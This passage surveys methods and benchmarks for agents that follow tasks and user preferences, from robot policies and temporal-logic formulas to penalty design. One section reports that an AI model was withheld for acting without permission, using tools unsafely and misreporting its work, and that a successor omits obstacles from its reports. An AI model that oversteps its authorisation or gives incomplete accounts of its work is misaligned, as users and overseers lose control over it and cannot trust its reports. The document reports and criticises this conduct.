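Misunderstandings can arise in the first two steps. The video generator is sensitive to wording and failed on "kick" for one of the bodies. The matching step sometimes picks an image because of its background, or confuses a simulated walker's head with its legs, which look almost the same. The user can view the clip and the matched images before the agent moves, without any knowledge of logic. If the clip is wrong, the user can rephrase the request or supply a video instead.

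Skipping the video makes the agent perform worse and makes it harder to check. When Sikchi and colleagues trained a small network to map language directly to a task vector, the win rate on the walker fell from 91.4% to 65.7%.

### A sentence as direct input to the policy

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a sentence as input and output robot movements, without such an intermediate step. They learn these movements from demonstrations paired with instructions. Nobody has to define a vocabulary, and the policy accepts any sentence. But any misunderstanding happens inside the network, and the user sees only the resulting behaviour. If the robot puts a cup in the wrong place, the user can't easily tell whether it misread the sentence, failed to recognise the cup or was unable to make the right movement.

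Pan and colleagues tested one such model, Flower, on sequences of five short skills, such as opening a drawer and pushing a block. The user's preference set the order. Flower completed all five skills in the right order in 39% to 61% of trials, depending on the sequence. Fine-tuning it on examples of the requested order raised this to 52% to 88%, but each new preference requires retraining.

### How ReStruct changes a policy's structure

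ReStruct, the robot system by Pan and colleagues introduced earlier, translates the user's sentence into a formula and uses the formula to edit part of the policy. Pan and colleagues train the policy by behaviour cloning (copying demonstrations) rather than by reinforcement learning, but the problem after training is the same, because a user wants something new from a network that no longer changes.

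The policy has two parts. The upper part is a state machine that Pan and colleagues call the skeleton. Its states are phases of the task, such as reaching and grasping. A program clusters similar observations, and the clusters serve as the skeleton's concepts. Each transition between phases stores actions from the demonstrations. The lower part is a controller that blends the stored actions to suit the current image, adds a correction, and keeps the result within the range of the stored actions.

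A vision-language model receives the request, example images from each cluster and a few demonstrations. If the request distinguishes between things in the same cluster, the model splits that cluster. For example, it might split "pick" into "pick red cube" and "pick blue cube". PRESCA would ask the user to label images, whereas ReStruct relies on the model. The user could inspect the split, because the model lists which images go into each new cluster and gives a one-sentence criterion.

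The model then writes a formula over the clusters, and a standard program turns the formula into an automaton. For "pick red cube first", Pan and colleagues give the formula $\mathsf{F}(\textit{red} \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{F}\,\textit{blue})$. Its automaton needs three memory states, and a run must end in the third.

| Order of picking | Memory state after each pick | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue | Red picked; blue picked after red | Accepted |
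| Blue, red | No red yet; red picked | Rejected |
| Blue, red, blue | No red yet; red picked; blue picked after red | Accepted |

The third run satisfies the formula even though the robot picks the blue cube first. This makes no difference if the robot picks each cube only once. Otherwise the request needs a stricter formula, such as $\neg\textit{blue}\ \mathsf{U}\ \textit{red}$ together with $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{blue}$. A user who sees only the sentence and the robot might not notice the mistake until the robot drops a cube and tries again.

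ReStruct next combines the automaton with the skeleton. Each state of this product pairs a phase of the task with a memory state of the automaton, and the two change together as the robot encounters new clusters. Sequences that violate the formula cannot reach an accepting state.

The remaining sequences satisfy the formula, but the robot may be unable to carry them out. For example, the formula allows the robot to grip a can from above, but that grip leaves too little vertical clearance to put the can on a shelf. ReStruct therefore replays stored demonstrations through the product. It discards any demonstration that has no valid next transition or ends outside the accepting states. It then copies the actions from the demonstrations it keeps onto the transitions they use, and deletes all other transitions. The controller stays the same but now blends different actions.

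The system needs replay to follow preferences reliably. Without it, the robot stacked cubes according to the first of two preferences in 14.1% of trials, compared with 98.4% for the full system. For inserting a peg, the figures were 64.1% without replay and 95.3% for the full system.

### ReStruct compared with π0.5

Pan and colleagues report that ReStruct completed the task and followed the preference in 70.9% of trials in simulation and 92.5% on a real robot. They gave the same requests as prompts to π0.5, a vision-language-action model trained on the same demonstrations, and it averaged 33.7% in simulation. The table covers all five simulated preferences and four of the five tested on the real robot.

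| Task | π0.5, task done | π0.5, done as asked | ReStruct, task done | ReStruct, done as asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes, first preference | 85.9% | 37.5% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Stack cubes, second preference | 73.4% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Insert a peg | 75.0% | 50.0% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Push a T-shaped block, first preference | 31.2% | 26.6% | 53.1% | 50.0% |
| Push a T-shaped block, second preference | 12.5% | 6.2% | 43.8% | 34.4% |
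| Carry a teapot (real robot) | 81.2% | 18.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Put cans in bowls (real robot) | 78.1% | 43.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Cover blocks with cones, first preference (real robot) | 43.8% | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Cover blocks with cones, second preference (real robot) | 34.4% | 9.4% | 78.1% | 78.1% |

π0.5 often completes the task without following the user's preference. It carried the teapot across the table in 81.2% of trials, but in most of these it didn't take the kind of path the user asked for, even though its demonstrations included paths both close to a power strip and far from it. Even its better results may be partly due to chance. The peg task accepts either end of the peg, so if the preference was about which end to insert, a policy that ignored it would still comply in about half of its successful trials. π0.5 complied in two-thirds of its successful trials.

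The comparison doesn't isolate how well each system understands language, because ReStruct can use a separate vision-language model and stored demonstrations when a request arrives, while π0.5 has only the prompt. The test with Flower is more informative because Pan and colleagues extracted ReStruct's skeleton from Flower. The steered version completed the five skills in the requested order in 77% to 94% of trials and outperformed the fine-tuned Flower on every sequence.

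ReStruct did worst at pushing the T-shaped block, largely because the policy is weak at that task, succeeding in only 46.9% of trials when given no preference. Steering adds to the difficulty because the new stored actions favour the requested behaviour while the frozen network still tends towards what it originally learned.

The method also depends on the formula, so a mistranslation can make the policy both fail at the task and violate the preference. It can only recombine demonstrated movements, and it needs enough examples of each. When the skeleton was built from 10 demonstrations instead of 50, success under the first cube-stacking preference fell from 98.4% to 79.7%. Other kinds of policy must first be converted into this two-part form, which lowers performance somewhat.

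### When a preference replaces the task

Pan and colleagues use the word "preference" broadly, as their can-sorting test shows. The original task is to put each coloured can into the bowl of the same colour. The preference is for different pairings, such as the red can in the blue bowl, which no demonstration contains. ReStruct satisfied this preference in every trial.

Putting a red can in a blue bowl conflicts with sorting cans by colour, so the request replaces the original goal and the robot can't satisfy both. The table nevertheless gives ReStruct 100% for completing the task and 100% for following the preference, so "task done" must mean something looser here than sorting by colour. In the terms of Abel and colleagues' definition, the can request replaces the set of acceptable policies with another set. The teapot request only narrows the set, because the destination stays the same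 and the user chooses among the ways of getting there.

Most researchers would call "Put the can into the shelf" a task. But if the robot learned to put cans in the bin, as in the example Pan and colleagues use to introduce their method, this request belongs with the can-sorting one. Whether it is called a task or a preference, ReStruct handles it the same way as the teapot request, with a formula, a product and a replay.

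### Language-model agents

Agents built on large language models usually operate software rather than robot arms. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, then leave the parameters fixed while people use them. The user writes the task and its limits in the same message, such as "find out why the payment page is slow, but don't change anything on the live server". The network receives both as text. Unless the developer adds a separate safeguard, no automaton removes the forbidden actions, so the limit holds only if training has made the agent follow such instructions.

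Some limits on what the agent may do aren't stated in the request. A logical formula permits everything it doesn't rule out, but a person who asks for help with a slow page hasn't authorised the agent to upload customer data to an outside service. The agent has to recognise when an action would exceed its authority and ask before taking it.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it didn't do this reliably enough. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* adds that the model would go ahead without asking permission and sometimes used external tools even when that might be unsafe.

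Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up when a task becomes difficult. The same model had become less lazy. A developer may have to balance the two in training, but a user who writes "don't change anything on the live server" probably means it as a hard constraint, and extra persistence can't make up for breaking it.

The inaccurate reports make such violations harder to notice, because the user of a software agent may learn what it did mainly from its own summary, whereas anyone watching a robot can see which way it carries the teapot. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), citing OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra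 and a lighter model released with it more often leave out obstacles they met when they report on their work. OpenAI says it is investigating the cause. It has also built a central system that monitors its models' tasks and can stop them, so the company can check what an agent did without relying on the agent's own account.

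## One request written as a task and as a preference

Suppose a user tells the ladder agent, "Deliver the ladder, but keep out of the storage area." An engineer can write the whole sentence as a formula and treat it as the task, or keep the agent's existing reward for delivery and add a penalty for entering the storage area, as PRESCA does. With a large enough penalty and a plank on the map, both versions produce the same behaviour. The behaviour differs when the penalty is too small or when the agent can't deliver the ladder without entering the storage area.

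### The formula

With $l$ for a ladder at the docker and $s$ for an agent in storage, as before, the formula is

$$\mathsf{F}\,l \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg s$$

If each run ends at the delivery, the automaton needs only three memory states, as it did for $\neg s\ \mathsf{U}\ l$. The agent trains on a reward defined over pairs of environment and memory states, as *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) describes. In LTL2Action's scheme, the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure.

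The formula therefore ends up as a reward, just like the penalty. But under this reward the agent loses as much reward for one step in storage as for ten, and nothing it does afterwards can make up for the first step.

### The penalty

In Soni and colleagues' experiments, the agent gets a reward of 1 for the delivery and loses 0.0045 at every step. It also gets 2 for picking up the broken ladder, so an agent without PRESCA always goes through storage. Once the classifier is ready, the agent loses 2 whenever it visits a state that the classifier marks as storage.

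To compare the routes, assume that there is no discounting, that the plank route takes 30 steps, and that the storage route takes 24, regardless of how many of those 24 are in storage. These path lengths are invented, but the rewards are from the experiment.

| Route | Steps in storage | Original return | Return with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plank | 0 | 1 − 0.135 = 0.865 | 0.865 |
| Storage | 1 | 3 − 0.108 = 2.892 | 0.892 |
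| Storage | 2 | 2.892 | −1.108 |
| Storage | 3 | 2.892 | −3.108 |

With a single step in storage, the penalty exactly cancels the bonus, and the agent still takes the storage route because it is shorter. For any penalty $p$ per step, $k$ steps in storage, and path lengths $n_P$ (plank) and $n_S$ (storage), the plank route wins only if

$$p\,k > 2 + 0.0045\,(n_P - n_S)$$

With the assumed lengths, the penalty has to exceed 2.027 if the agent spends one step in storage, 1.014 if it spends two and 0.676 if it spends three. The bonus accounts for nearly all of each threshold. Even if the plank route were 50 steps longer, the right-hand side would rise only to 2.225.

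In practice, the agent is probably in storage for at least two states, because it has to be inside to pick up the broken ladder and is still inside just afterwards. A penalty of 2 is then ample, which fits the perfect scores on all ten maps.

However, the agent is penalised only for the states that the classifier marks. If the classifier recognises storage while the broken ladder is on the floor but not once the agent is carrying it, the agent is penalised for only one state and takes the shortcut. The agent also prefers the shortcut if the classifier wrongly marks one unavoidable state on the plank route, because that route's return falls to −1.135, slightly below the −1.108 for two steps in storage.

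An engineer could choose a much larger penalty, or an infinite one. The penalty that Wu and colleagues study becomes infinite when an action might lead to an outcome that the designer gave zero probability. In one of their examples, an action has a 70% chance of the unwanted outcome, and raising the designer's probability for that outcome from 0 to 0.001 lowers the penalty to about 4.22. Wu and colleagues point out that this change defines a different objective. An infinite penalty expresses "never" more faithfully, but it is useless if every policy carries some risk of entering storage, because every policy then has a return of minus infinity.

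Under the strict tie-breaker definition of Tripathi and colleagues, this user's wish is not a preference, because the storage route, which the user dislikes, earns 2.892 on the original reward and the plank route only 0.865. Without the bonus for the broken ladder, the storage route would earn 0.892. The two routes would then be nearly tied, and the looser version of the definition could count the wish as a preference. The user wants the same thing in both cases, so it is odd for the wish's status as a preference to depend on a bonus the experimenters chose.

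### A map without planks

If someone removes the planks, the agent can deliver the ladder only by going through storage, so no run on this map satisfies the formula. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines an optimal policy as one that reaches the highest attainable value of the specification. If the value is the probability of satisfying the formula, every policy now has value 0 and is therefore optimal, including one that goes in and out of storage without picking anything up.

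A particular training scheme may still favour one of them. Under LTL2Action's rewards, the agent gets -1 for entering storage and 0 for staying idle, so it stays idle. It does so because of how the engineers turned formulas into rewards. The user has not said that doing nothing is better than delivering through storage.

The penalised agent's choice depends on the numbers. Assume that the storage route still takes 24 steps, two of them in storage, and that an idle agent incurs the step cost until a time limit ends the run. Under two invented limits, staying idle has a return of −0.9 (200 steps) or −1.35 (300 steps).

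| Penalty per step in storage | Return of the storage route | Best choice, 200-step limit | Best choice, 300-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.108 | Storage | Storage |
| 2 | −1.108 | Idle | Storage |
| 3 | −3.108 | Idle | Idle |

A penalty of 1.5 keeps the agent out of storage when there are planks, so an engineer who tested it only on such maps would never see it go in. On the map without planks, the same agent enters storage. A penalty of 2 keeps it out under the shorter time limit but not the longer one. With no time limit and no discounting, idling loses more reward than any finite penalty, so the agent always goes through storage.

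Soni and colleagues rely on a penalty large enough that every optimal policy reaches the goal and avoids storage. No penalty can achieve this if no policy does both. In that case, a user who wants the ladder but dislikes the mess in storage would probably accept the storage route, while one who knows the floor is unsafe would want the agent to stop. The penalty has to represent both wishes, and a user who has only said "keep out" hasn't indicated which one they mean.

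An explicit priority would settle the matter. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow personal preferences, always puts the original task first, so under its rule delivering through storage would be the right response. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) mentions minimum-violation planning as an established approach, in which the planner serves the goals with higher priority and violates the others as little as possible. Such a planner would go through storage and leave quickly if the user ranked delivery first, but would stay out of storage if the user ranked avoidance first.

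### Which differences come from the form

The table compares the formula, as StructLTL or SemLTL would use it, with PRESCA's penalty.

| | Formula | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Both concepts need groundings before training | PRESCA can learn *in_storage_area* if a causal chain links it to a known concept |
| Who pays for it | Engineers, in advance | The first user, with 303 to 382 labels in the tests |
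| Retraining | None for a new formula | The agent trains again for each new preference |
| Both wishes can't be met | Every run fails equally | The penalty, the bonus and the time limit decide |
| What the user can check | The formula, and whether a recorded run satisfies it | Which images the classifier marks as storage |

The first three rows describe the systems rather than the two ways of writing the request. An engineer could use PRESCA's classifier as the grounding for $s$ and then train a formula-following policy with it. The penalty doesn't always require retraining. In the earlier successor-feature example, the agent switched to the plank route as soon as the user put a weight of −2 on time in storage. The names don't reliably distinguish the two ways of writing a request either, since ReStruct calls its requests preferences but translates them into formulas.

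The formula and the penalty treat failure differently. The formula only sorts runs into successes and failures, while the penalty gives each run a number and so ranks the failures too. If something accidentally pushes the agent into storage, the run has already failed the formula, and the agent has no further reason to leave or to deliver the ladder. Under the penalty, the agent loses 2 for every further step inside and can still earn 1 for the delivery, so it usually has a reason to do both.

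The formula makes compliance easier to check. If the grounding is correct, anyone can check a record of a run to see whether $s$ was ever true. With a model of the environment, a program can also find out before the agent moves that no route satisfies the formula, and the system can then ask the user what to give up. With the penalty, the user gets no such warning. A user who knows only that the penalty is 2 can't tell whether the agent will comply, because that also depends on the bonus and the path lengths.

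An engineer can also split the request between the two forms, keeping the original reward for the delivery and imposing $\mathsf{G}\,\neg s$ as a constraint. *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback* (Shah, 2026) has a chapter on training policies under such constraints. With this constraint, the agent in the ladder world would take the plank route for 0.865 whatever the bonus for the broken ladder, and nobody would have to choose a penalty. On the map without planks, it would stay idle, which is right only if the user meant "never".

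### From an automaton to comparison labels

The problem with PRESCA's penalty was that someone had to choose its value. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing reward values by using a task automaton only to rank runs. A program uses the automaton to label the better run in each pair, as a person does in comparison learning.

The basic ranking uses the score

$$\text{score}(\tau) = w_s\,N_s(\tau) - w_d\,d(\tau)$$

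where $N_s$ is the number of subgoals that run $\tau$ completed in the right order and $d$ is the distance from where it ended to the next subgoal or the final goal. The weight $w_s$ is much larger than $w_d$, so distance matters mainly between runs that have completed equally many subgoals.

The program then fits a reward function whose total for a run is $\hat R(\tau)$. For each preferred run $\tau_p$ and its rival $\tau_n$, it reduces

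$$\max\big(0,\; m - (\hat R(\tau_p) - \hat R(\tau_n))\big)$$

With a margin $m$ of 1, the loss is 0.5 if the preferred run totals 2 and the other totals 1.5. Once the preferred run is at least 1 ahead, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. The learned reward also takes the automaton's memory state as an input.

In the ladder world, this conversion can lose the wish to stay out of storage. For example, suppose $w_s = 100$ and $w_d = 1$, and the subgoals are "get a ladder" and "deliver it". A delivery that avoids storage and one that goes through it both score 200, so the program ranks them equally. An engineer can correct this by adding a dead-end state that the automaton enters when the agent enters storage, after which no further subgoal counts. But the violation itself still carries no deduction. An agent that crafts its ladder and then cuts through storage keeps its 100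 points, minus a small deduction for distance, so it ranks above an agent that has stayed out of storage but has no ladder yet.

Alinejad and colleagues also propose a score that adds up a value for every transition in the automaton, taking the values from an agent trained in a simpler environment. A transition into the dead end could then have a low value. In a test with 200 unfinished runs, the agent completed the task 94% of the time when it continued from high-scoring runs and 73% of the time when it continued from low-scoring ones.

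Even a perfect ranking doesn't show how much better one run is than another, which matters when the agent can't be sure of the result. Suppose the labels rank a clean delivery first, a delivery through storage second and no delivery last. Learned totals of 1, 0.9 and 0 fit these labels, as do totals of 1, 0.1 and 0, and both have zero loss if the margin is 0.1. If the plank route gives a clean delivery 60% of the time and no delivery otherwise, it is worth 0.6 on average under either set of totals. The storage route, if it always succeeds, is worth 0.9 under the first set and 0.1 under the second, so the labels don't determine which route the agent takes.

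Alinejad and colleagues prove that the learned policy is close to optimal, but this doesn't remove the difficulty, since they assume that the learned totals are close to the true ones for most runs. Comparisons alone can't establish that, because doubling every learned reward doesn't change any rankings.

In the experiments, the version that keeps relearning its reward from new runs earned the most reward per step in two of four small grid worlds and was competitive in the other two. On a terrain-crossing task and a simulated warehouse, that version and a simpler one that learns the reward only once both beat a hand-written reward and reward machines. So learning the reward values can work better than choosing them by hand. But all six tasks require completing subgoals in order, so they don't test how well the method preserves a prohibition.

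### From comparisons to a specification

The conversion also works in the other direction. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023) infer an automaton by asking whether a run is acceptable and which of two runs is better. They assume that the user never prefers an unacceptable run to an acceptable one. A user who rejects the storage route but prefers it to a clean delivery that takes all day would violate this assumption.

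A comparison rules out fewer specifications than a yes-or-no answer. Suppose one run delivers cleanly and another delivers through storage. A specification can accept both runs, neither, only the clean one, or only the storage one. If the user prefers the clean run, that rules out only the last possibility. If the user says the storage run is unacceptable, that also rules out accepting both. Comparisons alone can never identify the right specification, because one that accepts every run and one that accepts none are compatible with any ranking.

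Shah and colleagues still use comparisons because earlier research found that people answer them more accurately. In their main test, a robot starts with the rules that it must avoid lava and reach a charging station, and it has to learn that it must dry off between touching water and charging. Each time they doubled the penalty for a yes-or-no answer, the system replaced some of those answers with comparisons, using about two comparisons for each answer. A program played the user and also supplied a counterexample whenever the system guessed the wrong automaton, which a person could do reliably only by already knowing the correct one.

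The learned automaton can only label a run a success or a failure, so it discards the user's ranking of failures. During teaching, the user may well have compared delivering through storage with not delivering at all. On the map without planks, the agent needs the user's answer to that comparison, but the finished automaton doesn't contain it.

Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, keep the ranking by learning an automaton that has a value for each memory state and can serve as a reward machine. Comparisons determine the order of these values but not their size. When the system proposes a wrong automaton, the user, acting as teacher, must supply a run that shows the error, along with that run's correct value. The user therefore still has to choose numbers, and must also be able to rank every pair of runs or call them equal.

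Rahmani and Fu's method preserves more because it learns a preference automaton like the one described earlier, which lets a user answer that two runs are incomparable. Finding the smallest such automaton that fits a set of answers is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. But their algorithm finds the right one efficiently if the answers include enough comparisons to tell all the automaton's memory states and groups apart.

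Learning an automaton from comparisons takes many answers. For the pollinating robot, Rahmani and Fu generated random sequences of flowers and compared each with half of the others. With 50 sequences and at least 625 comparisons, the algorithm recovered the right automaton in one trial out of ten. With 200 sequences and at least 10,000 comparisons, it succeeded in nine out of ten. PRESCA's user gave fewer than 400 labels, but for a much simpler preference. Rahmani and Fu plan to let the system choose which comparisons to ask for, which should reduce the number needed. For now, a person who can say "keep out of the storage area" would do better to say it than to have a program infer it from comparisons.

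## How task following and preference following are tested

Developers of agents that follow formulas, goals or sentences usually report a success rate, the share of runs on unseen tasks in which the agent did what the specification required. StructLTL's success rate on the warehouse formulas was 80% to 99%. Developers of systems that learn a preference usually report the share of runs that respect it and the number of answers the user had to give. PRESCA respected the preference on all ten maps after 303 to 382 labels.

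These numbers can't be compared, because StructLTL's policy stays fixed while PRESCA's agent trains for each preference. StructLTL also has no count of answers, because its users answer no questions.

A fair comparison must weigh the effort of answering questions against the harm of failures. Suppose a label takes five seconds, so that 303 labels take about 25 minutes, and a rival agent needs no labels but enters storage in 5% of its runs. If cleaning up after each such run takes ten minutes, the labels save as much time as they took after about 50 runs. If it takes one minute, that requires about 500 runs. These figures are invented, but any ranking of the two systems depends on figures like them.

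### Why both rates belong in one result

In the ladder world, an idle agent would get a perfect score on a test of the preference alone, and an agent that always cuts through storage would get a perfect score on a test of delivery alone.

Two separate averages are better, but they don't show how often the agent did both. If an agent completes the task in 80% of runs and respects the preference in 80%, it may do both in as many as 80% of runs or as few as 60%. Failed runs can also inflate the preference score, since a robot that stalls before it reaches the cupboards can't open them in the wrong order. The most useful figure is therefore the share of runs in which the agent did both, with the separate rates beside it to show where it went wrong.

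*TellOnce* (2026), which tests whether coding agents remember a user's corrections, scores task quality and preference violations separately. It counts a question as violated if the agent breaks at least one applicable preference, so the violation rate depends on how many preferences a user has. An agent that respects each preference 90% of the time, independently of the others, would have a violation rate of 10% for a user with one preference and 41% for a user with five.

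A completion check can also penalise an agent for following instructions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users rate agents that operate websites for them. Some runs that counted as failures came from users who had asked only for a draft, or had asked to review the result first. When the agent delivered the draft, 62% of these users judged the task done. Their average satisfaction fell to 1.86 out of 5 after a check showed no change on the website, although the agent had been right to stop.

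The burden on the user matters in successful runs too. *RideWay* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for scoring only whether a tool-using agent succeeded. It adds an effort penalty that counts the agent's calls to software separately from its turns with the user, because ten database lookups try a user's patience less than ten questions do.

### How test design affects the result

A success rate on "unseen" formulas depends on whether only the letters are new, or whether the form of the formula or the combination of concepts is new too. A single average over all these kinds mostly reflects the mix the experimenters chose.

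Testing with simulated users who never make mistakes favours methods that can't recover from a wrong answer, because it measures how many answers a method needs but not how well it tolerates errors. The binary search in Relative Behavioral Attributes needed about four answers per trial. If a real user gets each answer wrong 5% of the time, the chance of four correct answers in a row is $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$, so roughly one search in five would exclude a value the user wanted. Comparison learning needed 85 or more answers. About four of them would be wrong at the same error rate, but the correct answers can outweigh them.

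Experimenters also tend to choose targets that a program can score, such as how fast a robot's feet land. That leaves out qualities such as how natural its walk looks, for which people's judgements are most useful.

Finally, the reported number of answers often excludes labels collected before the user arrived, such as the labels on the clips that Relative Behavioral Attributes learns from. Reporting these setup labels separately from the answers per request lets readers work out the total for their own number of users.

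### Whether behaviour follows the weights

Policies that take preference weights as input need another kind of test, because users expect the behaviour to change when they change a weight. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, by de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, shows that the standard measures can fail to detect a policy whose behaviour does not change with the weights at all.

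One standard measure is hypervolume. The tester runs the agent under many weights, plots the returns it achieves, and calculates how much of the space above a chosen reference point these results match or exceed. Another is expected utility,

$$\mathrm{EU} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{v} \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{w}\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of results the agent achieved and $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights. The maximum is the source of the trouble. For each list of weights, the formula credits the agent with the best result it achieved under any weights, even if it does something quite different when it receives that list.

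An invented example with two agents makes this plain. Each result gives the return for speed and then the return for quiet.

| Weights (speed, quiet) | Obedient agent | Contrary agent |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (10, 2) | (2, 10) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (7, 7) | (7, 7) |
| (0, 1) | (2, 10) | (10, 2) |

Both agents achieve the same three results, so they have the same hypervolume (61, with a reference point of (0, 0)) and the same expected utility over these weights (9). But the contrary agent's users actually get utilities of 2, 7 and 2, an average of 3.7.

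De las Heras Molins and colleagues define controllability for objective $d$ as

$$\mathrm{CO}^d = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\, f^d(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}})$$

where $\mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the list of returns the agent achieves when it receives $\mathbf{w}$, and $f^d$ measures how well the two match. In practice they use Spearman's rank correlation. The tester ranks the runs by the weight on the objective, ranks them again by the return on that objective, and calculates

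$$\rho^d = \frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(\mathrm{R}(W^d), \mathrm{R}(V^d)\big)}{\sigma_{\mathrm{R}(W^d)}\,\sigma_{\mathrm{R}(V^d)}}$$

Here $W^d$ and $V^d$ are the weights and returns for objective $d$, $\mathrm{R}$ replaces each value by its rank, $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The result is 1 if a higher weight always brings a higher return, −1 if it always brings a lower return, and near 0 if the return neither rises nor falls consistently as the weight increases. The obedient agent above scores 1 on both objectives, and the contrary agent scores −1 on both.

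The experiments used three video games and three kinds of agent. An ordinary agent trained on a single fixed sum of rewards. A "blind" agent trained with changing weights, but only the conditioned agent received the weights as input. The researchers trained 30 agents of each kind per game, selected the best, and tested it with 30 evenly spaced lists of weights.

| Game | Hypervolume, ordinary | Hypervolume, blind | Hypervolume, conditioned | Rank correlations, conditioned |
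|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team battle | 1.330 | 0.345 | 0.365 | Staying alive 0.520, experience 0.737, towers 0.056 |
| Snake | 1.168 | 0.310 | 1.021 | Food −0.160, remains of other snakes −0.655, staying alive 0.959 |
| Tetris | 0.127 | 0.118 | 0.428 | Clearing several lines 0.874, fast drops 0.733, rotation 0.695 |

The ordinary agent had both the highest hypervolume and the highest expected utility in two of the three games, although no user could influence it. It ignored preferences by design, so this result is evidence against the measures rather than evidence that published agents ignore their users. The Snake results raise more concern about whether agents follow preferences, because the conditioned agent received the weights, yet raising the weight on eating other snakes' remains lowered its return from eating them. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem with the reward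 design.

The main weakness of rank correlation is that it ignores the size of a change. The getting-up policy of PCHC scores a perfect 1 for staying upright after a push because its standing rate rose at every setting, from 62% to 97%, but a policy whose rate rose only from 62.1% to 62.5% could also score 1. A low correlation doesn't prove that an agent ignores the user's preferences either, because it may have to destroy towers to win, whatever weight the user gives them. The correlations should also be reported separately, because a sum can hide negative values. In Snake, the three correlations add up to 0.144, although two of them are negative.

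### Goals and rewards written by non-experts

All these tests assume that the user has given the agent the right goal, reward or weights. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested how well people without AI expertise can specify goals and rewards. Each participant watched a video of a robot, then tried to write a goal and a reward that would each produce the same behaviour.

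A specification is correct if the run in the video is optimal under it. It is underspecified if a different run is optimal too. It is overspecified if it is not underspecified but a smaller specification would also single out the run in the video. The size of a goal is the number of facts that must be true at the end, and the size of a reward is the number of fact-and-action pairs with a nonzero score.

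A reward of zero everywhere makes every run optimal, so it counts as correct for any video even though it doesn't distinguish the run shown from any other. A goal about the final state, by contrast, can never make a run with an avoidable detour optimal, because the optimal plan for a goal is the shortest one.

The main study had 30 participants from an online recruitment site, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. Fifteen wrote specifications and fifteen predicted behaviour. Each worked through three tasks: a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car picking up a passenger and recharging its battery. The tasks were deterministic, with six or seven facts and four or five actions. Rani and colleagues then ran two more versions of the specification-writing study.

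| Version | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original videos | 15 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Videos that point out when a fact becomes false | 5 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Suitcase task only, with scores for facts instead of fact-and-action pairs | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The error rate for goals in the original version was thus 82%, against 53% for rewards. Most of the wrong goals included a fact that was true only partway through the video, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the suitcase ended up on the floor. No final state can satisfy such a goal. (A row in the results table labels these errors as missing facts, but the text describes added ones.) The participants seem to have been describing a sequence of events in a language that can only describe the final state. A reward can include a score for picking up the suitcase, and so can a reward machine,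 which the paper suggests as a promising alternative.

Contrary to the researchers' expectation, correct specifications were more often overspecified than underspecified. In the original version, 36% of all rewards were correct but overspecified, meaning larger than necessary, and 9% were correct but underspecified, meaning they allowed other runs. Overspecification is usually safer because it restricts the agent somewhat, while an underspecified reward may produce behaviour that the user never saw.

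People still preferred goals. They took 82 seconds on average to write a goal and 149 to write a reward. They rated the workload of writing a reward higher (12.7 out of 20, against 9.4 for a goal), and 87% found goals easier. When the other fifteen participants picked the video that matched a given specification, they were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. With so few people and such small tasks, the study is weak evidence that goals and rewards are equally easy in general. It does show that how easy users find a type of specification is a poor guide to how accurately they use it.

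### Rewards written by experts

Experts run into this problem too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to design a reward for a small grid game. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, food and water are in different corners, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Each participant had to choose only four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

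Of the 30 experts, 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. While 83% of the rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. One expert ranked the four conditions in a seemingly sensible order, assigning −1 to being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 to being only thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, and 1 to being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because that earns about 0.3 at every step without the risk of becoming thirsty on the way to the food.

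Booth and colleagues recorded what the experts said as they worked, and 83% reasoned by ranking how good each condition is. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. A user who sets a penalty for the storage area could easily make the same mistake by considering how bad the storage area is instead of the total reward for the whole shortcut.

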